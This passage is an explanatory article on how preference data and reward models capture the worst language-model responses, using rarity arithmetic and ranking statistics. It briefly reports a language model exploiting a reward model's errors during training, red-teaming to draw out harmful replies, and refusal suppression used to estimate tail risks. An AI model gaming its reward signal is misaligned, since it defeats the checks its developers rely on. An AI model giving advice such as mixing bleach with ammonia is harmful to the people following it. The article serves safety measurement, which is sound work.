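# What preference data teaches reward models about a language model's worst responses

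## What is preference data, and how can it say little about bad responses?

Preference data is a record of judgements about which of two or more responses to the same prompt is better. Chatbot developers use it late in training, once a language model can write fluent text and follow instructions. People find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to score answers consistently. Developers use these judgements to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score meant to predict which responses people prefer. The scores then guide further training of the language model. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026) credits it with the success of ChatGPT in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and says it is now one part of a longer training process.

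Much preference data is collected to find good responses. Choosing the better of two answers doesn't require knowing how bad the other one is, and if a seriously harmful answer appears once in ten thousand samples, most datasets will contain very few of them. Reward models may therefore learn a lot about the difference between a fine answer and a slightly better one, but much less about answers that could hurt someone.

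### From sampled responses to a score

Collecting preference data starts with a prompt and a base policy, the language model that generates the candidate responses (sometimes several models are used). Someone then compares the candidates. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early case at the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two possible replies at each turn and picked the more helpful and honest one. In a separate red-teaming task, they tried to draw harmful replies out of the model and picked the more harmful one. Workers could also rate the strength of their preference, but the researchers used these ratings only to discard the weakest preferences. They recorded every other comparison as a win or loss of equal weight. The labels were also noisy, as Anthropic's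 researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

An AI model can do the comparing instead. For *ContraSafe-VL* (2026), a safety dataset for models that take images as well as text, nine models answered every query. A large model, Qwen3.5-397B, then judged the answers in pairs for harmlessness and helpfulness, seeing each pair in both orders. The answer with the highest combined score became the chosen response, and a random one of the other eight became the rejected response. A chosen and a rejected response to the same prompt make up a preference pair, so the dataset keeps only one pair from each set of nine answers.

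The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state into a single number, the score. Developers can sample n responses and keep the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-n selection. They can also use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To get scores out of wins and losses, one needs a rule that links the two. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

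P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The margin is the difference between the scores, r(A) − r(B). When the margin is zero, either response is equally likely to be preferred, and the probability that A is preferred approaches 1 as the margin grows. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the same rule, called Bradley-Terry, by assuming that a judge's impression of the quality difference varies around the true difference according to a logistic distribution.

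An invented example will help. Someone asks how to get mould off a bathroom wall.

| Response | What it contains | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | The right cleaner, how to stop the mould returning, a warning about mixing products | 2 |
| Good | The right cleaner, no warning | 1 |
| Mediocre | Vague advice to scrub | 0 |
| Harmful | A recommendation to mix bleach with ammonia, which gives off toxic gas | −3 |

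Nobody knows the true scores in practice, but this example assumes we do. The good response scores 1 point higher than the mediocre one, so the probability that an annotator picks it is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. Under this model, roughly one annotator in four will pick the mediocre response because of ordinary noise.

Training runs the rule backwards. For each preference pair the loss is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

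and the developer adjusts the reward model to make the average loss small. With a margin of 0 the loss on a pair is 0.69, with a margin of 1 it is 0.31, and with a margin of 5 it is below 0.01. A pair whose winner is already far ahead therefore has almost no further influence on the scores.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to all four scores in the table leaves every probability unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that the added constant can even differ from prompt to prompt without changing the fit, and concludes that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device". Theorists who want a unique solution have to add a constraint. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), for instance, require the parameters of their reward function to sum to zero in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*.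 The zero on the scale is therefore a convention and doesn't mark the line between acceptable and unacceptable responses.

If a mediocre response scores 3 points higher than a harmful one, a Bradley-Terry model gives it a probability of σ(3), about 95%, of being preferred. Two dangerous responses with scores of −3 and −6 would give the same 95%, and so would two excellent ones with scores of 5 and 2. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) points out that a Bradley-Terry model can show which response is better, but not whether either is acceptable.

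Such cases are common in real datasets. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to classify responses in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of safety comparisons, and it labeled 82.2% of the chosen responses unsafe. In the data released by Bai and colleagues, it labeled 87.2% of the rejected responses safe. Both figures depend on one AI judge and one safety policy, but they are too large to be explained by a few borderline calls. Kumar and colleagues describe the PKU labels as effectively inverted, which goes too far, because a label that picks the less harmful of two harmful answers is a correct comparison even though the chosen answer is unsafe.

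### Accuracy, calibration and two kinds of tail

Ranking accuracy, the share of test pairs that a reward model puts in the right order, is the number people usually quote. It has two weaknesses here. The first is that it is an average. Suppose the base policy produces a harmful response once in a thousand samples. Then only about 0.2% of randomly formed test pairs contain one, and a reward model that got all of those pairs wrong would lose 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, which is too little for anyone to notice.

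Accuracy also ignores the size of the margin. If a reward model scores the four mould responses 2, 1, 0 and −0.5, all six pairs are in the right order, so its accuracy is perfect. Yet its scores imply that people would prefer the mediocre response to the toxic recipe only 62% of the time, when the true figure is 95%. This is an error of calibration, which is the agreement between the preference probability that a margin implies and how often people actually choose that way.

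To check calibration, Bai and colleagues grouped test pairs by margin and compared the reward model's accuracy in each group with the Bradley-Terry curve. A reward model trained only on helpfulness data followed the curve very closely, while one trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident. They trusted the result only for responses like those in the training set. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) tested how well reward models' scores predicted the best of four candidate responses to each prompt in RewardBench 2, a public benchmark. Calibration and accuracy were strongly but imperfectly correlated, so both need to be measured. Their framework covers whole rankings, selected subsets and the top k places, but leaves out the worst k, which they consider much less relevant in practice. That is reasonable for ranking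 films, but when responses may be harmful, the worst ones are those we would most want to check.

"The tail" can also refer to either true quality or reward model scores. The lower and upper tails are the rare responses whose true quality is worst and best, regardless of how any reward model scores them. A score tail is the set of responses to which a reward model gives its most extreme scores, which may be wrong. If a reward model gives the bleach-and-ammonia recipe a 4, the recipe is in both the lower tail of quality and the upper score tail. This combination is the dangerous one because selection and training both favour high-scoring responses.

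Bai and colleagues saw something similar in their tests. One test compared two replies about US presidential elections, an honest but useless one that in effect said "I don't know" and a polished explanation with wrong numbers of electors. The reward model strongly favoured the polished one. People had written both replies, but the training data came only from language models, so the reward model had probably seen nothing like this pair in training. The bad reply was also misleading but hardly dangerous. Still, the reward model made a large error by scoring a bad reply above a better one.

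### How bad responses go missing

There are three quite different ways for preference data to leave a bad response's score loose.

The base policy may never produce the response, in which case the response appears in no pair and has no effect on the loss. Its score then depends entirely on what the reward model carries over from other text. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove a general version of this in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* Even with unlimited data, and even if Bradley-Terry is the right model, the fit is guaranteed to recover preferences only for the kinds of pairs in the data. The reward model may well give the recipe a low score without any relevant comparison, because it starts as a language model trained on a great deal of text about household chemicals, but this isn't guaranteed.

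In theory, thin coverage can hurt a policy even when data is plentiful. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with four possible responses in which a policy that picks the highest fitted score falls short of the best choice by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons one collects. The shortfall of a "pessimistic" method, which marks down responses that the data covers poorly, shrinks as the data grows. The construction assumes a simple linear reward and shows only that the problem can occur, not how often it does in real systems.

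The harmful response may also appear in the data, but only in comparisons with much better responses. With its true score of −3, it loses to the excellent response about 149 times in 150; with a score of −6, it would lose about 2,999 times in 3,000. In a few dozen comparisons, it would most likely lose every time in either case, so the labels cannot distinguish a bad response from a far worse one. Comparisons with the mediocre response would distinguish them better, but the data contain none.

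Pukdee and colleagues measure this kind of weakness with what they call connectivity. Connectivity is low when two scoring rules disagree about the responses one cares about but give nearly the same margins on the pairs in the dataset, so the data provides little basis for choosing between them. In a simulation with 16 responses, they varied how the rejected response was drawn. Very easy and very hard comparisons both lowered connectivity. Low connectivity went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not ensure good accuracy. They also trained simple reward models on real datasets and tested them on general instructions. PKU-SafeRLHF had the lowest connectivity to that test and gave 74.8% accuracy, against 82.2% for training data of the same kind as the test. This result supports the general idea, but it concerns transfer from safety data to everyday requests, and the worry here is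 about transfer in the opposite direction.

Finally, annotators may compare a harmful response with sensible alternatives but have no way to record how bad it is. Lambert notes that even when annotators give graded ratings, the most common practice is to reduce them to chosen and rejected. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians to choose between two AI answers to medical questions and rate each one from −2 to +2 on several criteria. Over 5,162 comparisons, the chosen answer had a lower harmlessness rating than the rejected one in 4.0% of cases, and a rating no higher in 46.0%. The second figure includes ties between two safe answers, where there was no difference to find. A developer who kept only the votes could not distinguish those ties from ties between two dangerous answers.

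### The claim

Any of these gaps can make preference data top-heavy, meaning that it constrains the scores of good responses much more tightly than those of bad ones. The claim to be tested is that top-heavy data makes reward models unreliable on rare harmful responses.

The claim is plausible, but it could easily be false. Pukdee and colleagues point out that a reward model ranks a pair correctly whenever its error in the margin is smaller than the true margin. In the mould example, excellent and good are 1 apart, while mediocre and harmful are 3 apart, so an error of 2 could swap the two best responses but would still leave the toxic recipe last. Harmful responses are so much worse than the others that a reward model can be quite inaccurate about them and still rank them at the bottom. For the claim to hold, either the errors on harmful responses must be large enough to cancel that gap,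 or the scores must be used for something that depends on the size of the gap as well as the order.

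## Do the worst responses get into the data at all?

Getting a rare harmful response into the data even once can take far more samples than a preference dataset contains.

Suppose every answer to a prompt has the same small probability p of being harmful. The chance that n answers include no harmful one is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3, so a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer requires about 3/p samples. If a base policy recommends mixing bleach with ammonia in one of every 10,000 answers to the mould question, a developer would need about 30,000 answers. For preference datasets, developers typically sample between two and nine answers per prompt. Two answers would include this advice 0.02% of the time, and nine would include it 0.09%.

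A dataset covers many prompts, which gives rare harmful responses more chances to appear. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia collected 40,476 comparisons, or about 81,000 responses, for the general-purpose dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference*. If one response in 10,000 were harmful, the dataset would contain about eight harmful responses, each in a single comparison and probably on a different subject from the others. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduced a much larger mixture of 40 million pairs, which would contain about 8,000 harmful responses at the same rate. A reward model could learn something from that many, but they would still appear in only one pair in 5,000.

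### What repeated sampling finds

How small p is depends on the model and the prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, using 313 openly harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. They used no jailbreaks (prompts crafted to get around safety training). Each model answered every request once with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next word, and then 10,000 times with ordinary random sampling. An AI judge scored every answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

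| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With so many samples per request, even rare mistakes by the judge matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even for a perfectly safe model. The Olmo figure limits how much of the result such mistakes could explain. The judge found no harmful answers to 82% of the requests given to Olmo, so if its false alarms are spread evenly across requests, there can be at most about two per 100,000 answers. At that rate, false alarms would affect about 18% of Llama-3.1-8B's requests, far below the observed 74%. Some of the harm is also mild. For example, one answer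 that scored 0.75 warned that fake passports are illegal and then gave general steps for making one.

Harmful answers are not always rare. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 876 harmful prompts, using 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (the setting that controls how random the sampling is). The model complied fully in 5.9% of cases and partly in 10.9%, and the outcome varied across the combinations for 32% of the prompts. Sampling a small model 20 times on each openly harmful prompt can therefore produce many bad responses.

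For the rarer cases, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, a standard way to estimate the probability of unlikely events. They first made an unsafe version of each model by weakening the pattern of internal activity associated with refusals. Then they sampled from the unsafe version and corrected for the change:

estimated probability = average of h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

Here x is a sampled answer, and h(x) is 1 if the judge calls it harmful and 0 otherwise. The original model produces x with probability p(x), and the unsafe model produces it with probability q(x). An answer that is 1,000 times more likely to come from the unsafe model than from the original gets a weight of one thousandth. The unsafe model must stay fairly close to the original, or a few answers with huge weights will dominate the average. Either blending the two models' predictions or letting the original take over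 after the opening words kept it close. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 samples were enough for probabilities around one in 10,000.

The method takes less compute than brute force, which let them test different wordings of the same request. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was just under one in a million. For one of 25 paraphrases, the most likely to get a harmful answer, it was 19%. A collector would need about 3 million samples of the original question to be 95% sure of seeing a harmful answer, but only about 15 of that paraphrase. The one-in-a-million estimate is rough, because brute force with 10,000 samples can't check a probability that small, but the difference is enormous. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) studied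 a different problem, extreme consumption of computing resources, and found that its estimated probability across twelve models also varied substantially with the mix of prompts. Someone looking for bad responses may therefore find more by writing more prompts than by drawing more samples from each.

### Rates in ordinary use

The models in the table are small and open, and Angell and colleagues tested only single exchanges and no models that reason before answering. OpenAI has published figures for much stronger models in everyday use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had an unreleased model write a new one. They used these replies to forecast the model's behaviour, then compared the forecasts with what it did after release. An AI grader labelled the replies, and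 the conversations came only from users who allow OpenAI to use their data.

For GPT-5.4, the grader found the following rates in real traffic. The last two columns apply the arithmetic above to them.

| Kind of reply | Rate per 100,000 replies | Samples for a 95% chance of one | Expected number in 81,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 930 | 261 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 110.2 | 2,700 | 89 |
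| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 19,000 | 13 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 65,000 | 4 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 81,000 | 3 |

A dataset the size of *HelpSteer3-Preference*, built from GPT-5.4's replies to ordinary traffic, would thus contain hundreds of fabrications but only three or four replies in each of the rarest categories. These rates are for a finished model, but developers often collect preferences on replies from earlier versions with less safety training. Those versions probably misbehave more, so the last column may be too low for them.

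A better model can produce some kinds of harm less often and others more often. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, the rate of violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 to 15.9 per 100,000 replies, while hateful content rose from 11.4 to 39.0. Some of this change may have little to do with the models, because rates also varied a good deal while a single model was in use.

Even this method misses rarer failures. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the same work, OpenAI puts the limit of its experiments at about one message in 200,000. Finding a new kind of misbehaviour takes more data than measuring a known one, because a single odd reply doesn't establish a pattern. Williams and colleagues required ten occurrences of a new kind. With about 700,000 samples, they could expect to find only those that occur in at least 0.003% of replies, or about one in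 35,000.

Strong models can still produce harmful text. *HarmProfile* (2026) collected more than 80,000 harmful outputs from 23 frontier models and found that more capable models produced outputs that were both more harmful and more varied. A developer can obtain such responses deliberately, but ordinary sampling will produce very few.

### How collection moves upward

Preference collection usually continues as the model improves, and each round draws its responses from a better source. Bai and colleagues documented this process in unusual detail. In the base stage, crowdworkers talked to a model trained to respond as if its prompt contained examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversations. In the rejection-sampling stage, that model usually generated 16 candidates, and a reward model selected which ones the crowdworkers saw. The online stage used models already trained with RLHF, which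 the researchers replaced about once a week for five weeks.

| Stage | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons | Red-teaming share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 44,000 | 42,000 | 49% |
| Rejection sampling | 52,000 | 2,000 | 4% |
| Online | 22,000 | 0 | 0% |

The counts reflect where the crowdworkers spent their effort, not how often the models misbehaved. By the end, nobody was collecting attempts to elicit harmful responses from the newest models, so any failures unique to those models had little chance of entering the data.

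The researchers had a good reason to concentrate on better responses. They had split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a language model to score well on one of the two. At first, the language model's scores rose on both reward models. As they rose further, the reward model used in training began to give higher scores than the other, a sign that the language model was exploiting that reward model's errors. Bai and colleagues attributed this to a shortage of data on high-scoring responses, which reinforcement learning pushes a model to produce, and their best current model was the natural source of more such data.

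It worked, at least for helpfulness. In a controlled test, crowdworkers clearly preferred a language model trained with an equal mixture of comparisons from all three stages to one trained with 44,000 comparisons from the base stage alone. The test left out harmlessness, so it is evidence about the upper tail only. Red-teamers picked the more harmful reply, so their data had the opposite gap, with few examples of a very good answer to a harmful request.

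Selection by score also changes which bad responses people see. Suppose one sample in 100 is harmful, and the reward model always ranks harmful samples last. Best-of-16 selection then picks a harmful sample only if all 16 are harmful, which practically never happens. If the reward model mistakenly ranks harmful samples first, one is picked whenever any appear among the 16, or about 15% of the time. The bad responses that reach annotators are therefore mostly ones the reward model overrates. This is a good reason to collect from the top, because overrated responses are the most likely to mislead later training. However, the bad responses that the reward model already ranks low keep their scores, and nobody checks how low those scores should be.

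### What public datasets keep

Several newer datasets and recipes remove bad responses after sampling them. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues used automated and manual checks to filter out profanity, illegal or harmful content, stereotypes and personal information. They also removed any pair that at least one of its three to five annotators marked as having no valid response. The remaining responses still vary a lot in competence, since they came from 17 models with between 2 billion and 340 billion parameters, but the filters removed most of what the dataset could have taught about dangerous responses. That is a sensible choice for a general-purpose dataset, and a developer can add safety data from elsewhere.

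Other researchers recommend dropping low-scoring responses because doing so improves benchmark results. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had an AI judge score eight responses per prompt from 0 to 9, then trained language models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. They advise choosing pairs in which both responses score at least 8, and also pairs whose scores differ by 2 or 3 points, but no pair can meet both criteria on a scale that ends at 9. They also favour prompts on which different models score about equally well, which tends to exclude prompts where one model fails badly. Better pairs raised the average score across six benchmarks by 2.46 points. The benchmarks cover chat, knowledge, instruction-following, coding, maths and reasoning, so the gain doesn't show whether the models became safer.

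Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, improve the worst responses by changing the prompt. Their method samples two responses, and if the lower reward-model score falls below a threshold, GPT-4o rewrites the prompt and the model responds again, for up to three rounds. The threshold was high, with only about the top 30% of the initial scores above it. One of their reasons is that in DPO, as with the Bradley-Terry loss, pairs with a wide margin soon stop affecting training. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, the rewritten prompts raised a Llama-3-8B model's win rate, adjusted for answer length, from 11.9% to 18.8%. Losing the discarded failures is reasonable when the goal is ordinary quality, but a safety developer might want to keep some of them, particularly where a clear prompt still produced a bad answer.

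Researchers can also use a reward model's scores to filter existing pairs. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, scored five public datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, the scores matched the recorded preference on only 70–80% of pairs. To build a new mixture, they first kept only pairs where the scores matched the label and the chosen response scored above a cut-off, generally the 25th percentile. They then added back some maths, code and instruction-following examples. The final mixture was 30% smaller than the best of the original datasets and gave better benchmark results.

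Both filters could remove useful data about the worst responses. The cut-off applies to the chosen response, so it tends to keep pairs of one good and one terrible response and discard pairs of two bad ones, which could have helped separate bad from worse. The agreement filter removes wrong labels, but it also removes correct labels wherever the reward model is mistaken. For example, if a person rejected a dangerous answer that the reward model scored higher, the filter would discard that pair. Djuhera and colleagues didn't test how often this happens, and their cut-offs are based on scores, which may not match true quality.

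The figures that dataset builders publish often make it hard to tell how bad the worst responses are. Wang and colleagues report that clear preferences between two responses were common for general, scientific and coding prompts, and near-ties for multilingual ones. Djuhera and colleagues report that margins in HelpSteer, an older Nvidia dataset, cluster near zero. Both findings describe the difference between two responses, which doesn't show how good either one is. The number of rejected responses doesn't show this either. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a dataset with 5,329 rejected responses and only 2,357 accepted ones, but an expert wrote the accepted answer in 91% of its pairs, and a model's answer can be decent and still lose to an expert's.

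Researchers have measured how bad responses are in absolute terms, but such measurements can miss dangerous ones. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) used an automatic toxicity detector on the public release of Bai and colleagues' data. More toxic responses were more likely to be rejected, but the toxicity scores of chosen and rejected responses overlapped heavily. Such a detector reacts to insults and threats, so it would probably miss a polite recommendation to mix bleach with ammonia.

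Public datasets may also differ from what the leading companies use, since most of those companies keep their preference data private. Some public datasets, such as PKU-SafeRLHF, do contain many bad responses. Such safety data fills much of the gap for openly harmful requests, but it helps less with the mould question, where the request is innocent and only the answer is dangerous. Red-teamers have little reason to ask that question, and a general dataset may filter out a rare bad answer to it. Such failures are also hard to measure. When Angell and colleagues studied flattery and invented facts, they used 20 leading questions for each, because typical harmless prompts produce these failures too rarely to check the estimates by brute-force sampling.

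## How much does a ranking reveal about its lowest items?

An annotator who ranks the four answers to the mould question will nearly always put the bleach-and-ammonia recipe last. That label is correct, but it would be the same if the recipe were twice as bad. How precisely a ranking determines the recipe's score depends on how many of the annotator's choices included the recipe and how close those choices were.

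### A ranking as a series of choices

The Bradley-Terry model handles two responses at a time. The Plackett-Luce model extends it to longer lists by treating a ranking as repeated choice of the best remaining item. The annotator picks the best response, sets it aside, picks the best of the rest, and carries on until one is left. At each step, the chance of picking response i from the set S of remaining responses is

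P(i from S) = e^r(i) / (sum of e^r(j) over every j in S)

With only two responses in S, this is the Bradley-Terry rule. The probability of a whole ranking is the product of its choices, so for four responses ranked a, b, c, d:

P(a, b, c, d) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b) + e^r(c) + e^r(d)) × e^r(b) / (e^r(b) + e^r(c) + e^r(d)) × e^r(c) / (e^r(c) + e^r(d))

The mould responses have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −3, so their weights e^r are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.05. The excellent response is ranked first 66% of the time. The good one is then ranked second 72% of the time, and the mediocre one then beats the harmful one 95% of the time. Multiplying these gives the correct order a probability of about 46%, which makes it the most likely of the 24 possible orders. More than half of all rankings would contain a mistake, but the harmful response would come last in about 95% of all rankings.

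Multiplying the probabilities of the choices together needs some justification, since the same annotator makes all of them. Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, describe an equivalent process that makes this clearer. Each item gets a random arrival time from an exponential distribution with mean e^−r, and the ranking is the order of arrival. The excellent response would arrive after 0.14 units of time on average, and the harmful one after 20. Exponential waiting times are memoryless, which means that however long an item has already taken, its remaining wait has the same distribution as at the start. Whenever one item arrives, the others in effect start again. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank*, use this property to derive the product.

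A developer can train a reward model on the logarithm of this product. For InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, OpenAI instead split each ranking of K responses into all K(K − 1)/2 pairs and applied the Bradley-Terry loss to them. Zhu and colleagues prove that the estimates from both methods approach the true scores as the data grow, if rankings follow Plackett-Luce and the reward is linear. The full-ranking method has the smaller error in large samples.

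Splitting a ranking into pairs can also produce estimated scores that stay wrong however much data one collects. To avoid this, anyone who pairs an item with something ranked below it must pair it with everything ranked below it, all with equal weight. Earlier researchers proved this rule, and Khetan and Oh (2016) explain it in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*. Keeping only the best-vs-worst pair from a longer ranking breaks the rule.

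### What each choice adds

Fisher information measures how tightly data fix an unknown number. It is the curvature of the log-likelihood, which describes how sharply the probability of the observed data falls as the number moves away from its best-fitting value. When the curvature is low, a wide range of values fits the data almost equally well.

For a single choice, the log-likelihood is

r(winner) − log(sum of e^r(j) over every j in S)

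Let p be response i's chance of winning this choice. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to r(i) is 1 − p if i wins and −p if it loses. The second derivative is −p(1 − p) in both cases, so the choice adds p(1 − p) units of information about r(i). This amount is largest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5, and it shrinks towards zero as the result becomes predictable.

Here are the figures for the mould responses when the ranking comes out in its likeliest order:

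| Response | Choice among four | Choice among three | Choice between two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.224 | – | – | 0.224 |
| Good | 0.184 | 0.201 | – | 0.385 |
| Mediocre | 0.082 | 0.195 | 0.045 | 0.322 |
| Harmful | 0.004 | 0.013 | 0.045 | 0.063 |

If annotators name only the best response, each label adds about 50 times as much information about the excellent response as about the harmful one. A full ranking raises the total information about the harmful response from 0.004 to 0.063. About 72% of that total comes from the last comparison, in which the annotator ranks vague advice to scrub above the response that would produce toxic gas.

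The standard error of a score is roughly 1 / √(number of labels × information per label), if all the other scores are known. To reduce it to half a point, a developer who collected only top choices would need about 18 labels for the excellent response and 900 for the harmful one. Full rankings, which require two extra choices per list, would reduce the 900 to about 80, after averaging over all possible orders.

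These calculations treat every response's score as a separate unknown. A real reward model computes scores from text, so labels on other dangerous cleaning advice would also help it score this recipe. The figures measure what labels on the recipe itself contribute. The reward model's final error could be much smaller, or larger if it generalises badly.

Nothing in the Plackett-Luce model itself favours the top. In a full ranking, the first-placed item takes part in only one choice, while the last two take part in all of them. Suppose that four responses are equally good, so that luck decides the order. Each can then expect the same information from a full ranking:

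1 − (1/k) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k)

For k = 4 this is 0.48. Hajek and colleagues derive a limit on estimation error that contains the same expression. Recording only the top choice would also give equal information about each of the four responses, about 0.19. The data contain more information about the better responses than the worse ones when the responses differ in quality and either the ranking stops early or the worst response is so far behind that it is almost certain to lose even its last comparison.

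### Rankings that stop early

Khetan and Oh simulated the first of these. They gave 1,024 items true scores between −2 and 2. Each of 16,000 simulated users ranked 128 random items according to Plackett-Luce and disclosed which items held 16 of the positions. When those were the top 16, the estimated scores had much larger errors for weak items than for strong ones, because weak items seldom ranked that high. When the 16 positions were instead scattered at random through the ranking, the errors were about the same for every item and smaller overall.

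Using only the bottom of each ranking has the opposite effect. In another simulation, users disclosed only the order of their bottom eight out of 128 items. The estimates were good for about 400 of the weakest items, but around 200 of the strongest appeared in no comparisons. More data steadily reduced the error on the weakest 400 but barely changed the overall error. Khetan and Oh prove an error bound of this kind for the very weakest items, 32 in this set-up. Good estimates for both the strongest and weakest items would require labels from both ends of the list.

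They also prove a more reassuring result about top rankings. If each user ranks their favourite few items, the typical error across all items shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the total number of ranked positions. Because the guarantee is an average over items, errors on a few bad ones can still be large. The bound also contains the factor (1 + e^(2b))², where b is the gap between the highest and lowest true scores. This factor is about 70 for a gap of 1, but nearly 500 million for the gap of 5 in the mould example. The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing about lists that contain a terrible response, although the actual error may be far smaller.

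People often leave rankings incomplete even when they could rank every option. In *Choosing to Rank*, Ragain and Ugander (2018) studied three Irish elections in which voters could rank as many candidates as they liked. Many voters ranked only a few candidates, and hardly any ranked them all. Getting the top places right therefore improves a model's fit to such ballots more than getting the bottom places right.

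Leaving the bottom of a list unranked loses nothing for some purposes, such as finding an item close to the best. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, studied how many rounds of feedback this takes. If each round reveals only the winner of k items, the number of rounds is of the same order as with pairs, however large k is, because more items compete for the single top place. If each round reveals the top m items in order, the number falls by a factor of about m. Neither result requires good estimates for the bad items, so a developer guided by them would have no reason to ask about the bottom of the list. This approach suits best-of-n selection well, as long as the bad items do lose to better ones.

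### Saturation

A full ranking helps less when the last comparison is too easy. A harmful response at −3 and a far worse one at −6 both lose to the excellent response almost every time, but comparisons with other responses distinguish them better. The table shows how many of 1,000 comparisons each would win against each of three opponents.

| Opponent | Wins for the response at −3 | Wins for the response at −6 |
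|---|---|---|
| Excellent response, at 2 | 6.7 | 0.3 |
| Mediocre response, at 0 | 47 | 2.5 |
| Another bad response, at −4 | 731 | 119 |

Ten comparisons with the bad response at −4 would usually be enough to tell the response at −3 from the one at −6. If we called a response the milder one whenever it won at least five of the ten, we would be right about 97% of the time for the response at −3 and over 99% of the time for the one at −6. Comparisons give less information when one side wins too predictably. This is called saturation, and comparing bad responses with each other avoids it.

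Saturation also affects outstanding responses. Hajek and colleagues point out that if an item is far enough above all the others, it will almost certainly come first and nobody can estimate its score accurately, so they limit the range of scores. In practice, the problem affects harmful responses more because they can be so much worse than anything else in the list and because they rarely appear together. If one answer in 10,000 recommends the toxic mixture, the chance that nine samples include two such answers is about one in 2.8 million, so somebody has to put bad responses in the same list deliberately to compare them.

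Comparing bad responses only with each other would show that a −3 response is better than a −6 response, but not how far either is below a mediocre one. Hajek and colleagues represent comparisons as a graph, in which a line joins two items whenever some user ranks both. Their lower bound on the estimation error is infinite if the graph splits into two unconnected parts, because the data don't show how the items in one part compare with those in the other. The consequences are milder for a reward model, since the text of the responses may still indicate which group is better.

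Having only a few comparisons between two groups of items can be nearly as bad as having none. Khetan and Oh tested a barbell-shaped graph, in which users compared items mostly within two groups and only one small set of items linked them. When scores were assigned at random, the estimation error barely changed as the number of items grew. But when one group had uniformly low scores and the other uniformly high ones, the error rose with the number of items. Preference data could easily have this second structure if annotators mostly compared ordinary answers with each other and red-teamed answers with each other. Comparisons between harmful and mediocre responses are the natural link, because their outcomes are less predictable than those of comparisons between harmful and excellent ones.

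The number of comparisons also matters, whatever their difficulty. Hajek and colleagues prove that, for any estimation method, some set of scores makes the total squared error at least proportional to the sum of 1/d over the items (leaving out the least-ranked one), where d is the number of users who ranked the item. One item that appears in a single ranking adds as much to this sum as 100 items that each appear in 100 rankings. This limit holds even if the estimator is given the noisy impressions behind each user's ranking. It again assumes that every item has its own independent score, so a reward model can do better, but only by generalising from other responses.

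### Choosing the best or striking out the worst

An annotator could also build the ranking from the bottom, by striking out the worst response, then the worst of those left, and so on. *Choice by Elimination via Deep Neural Networks* (2016) sets out the corresponding "reverse" Plackett-Luce model, in which the chance of striking out response i is

e^−r(i) / (sum of e^−r(j) over every remaining j)

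An item with twice the weight is half as likely to be eliminated next. This model differs from the one that builds the ranking from the other end. An example is the order 4, 1, 2 for three items with weights of 4, 2 and 1.

- Best first: the item with weight 4 wins with probability 4/7, then 1 beats 2 with probability 1/3. The product is 0.190.
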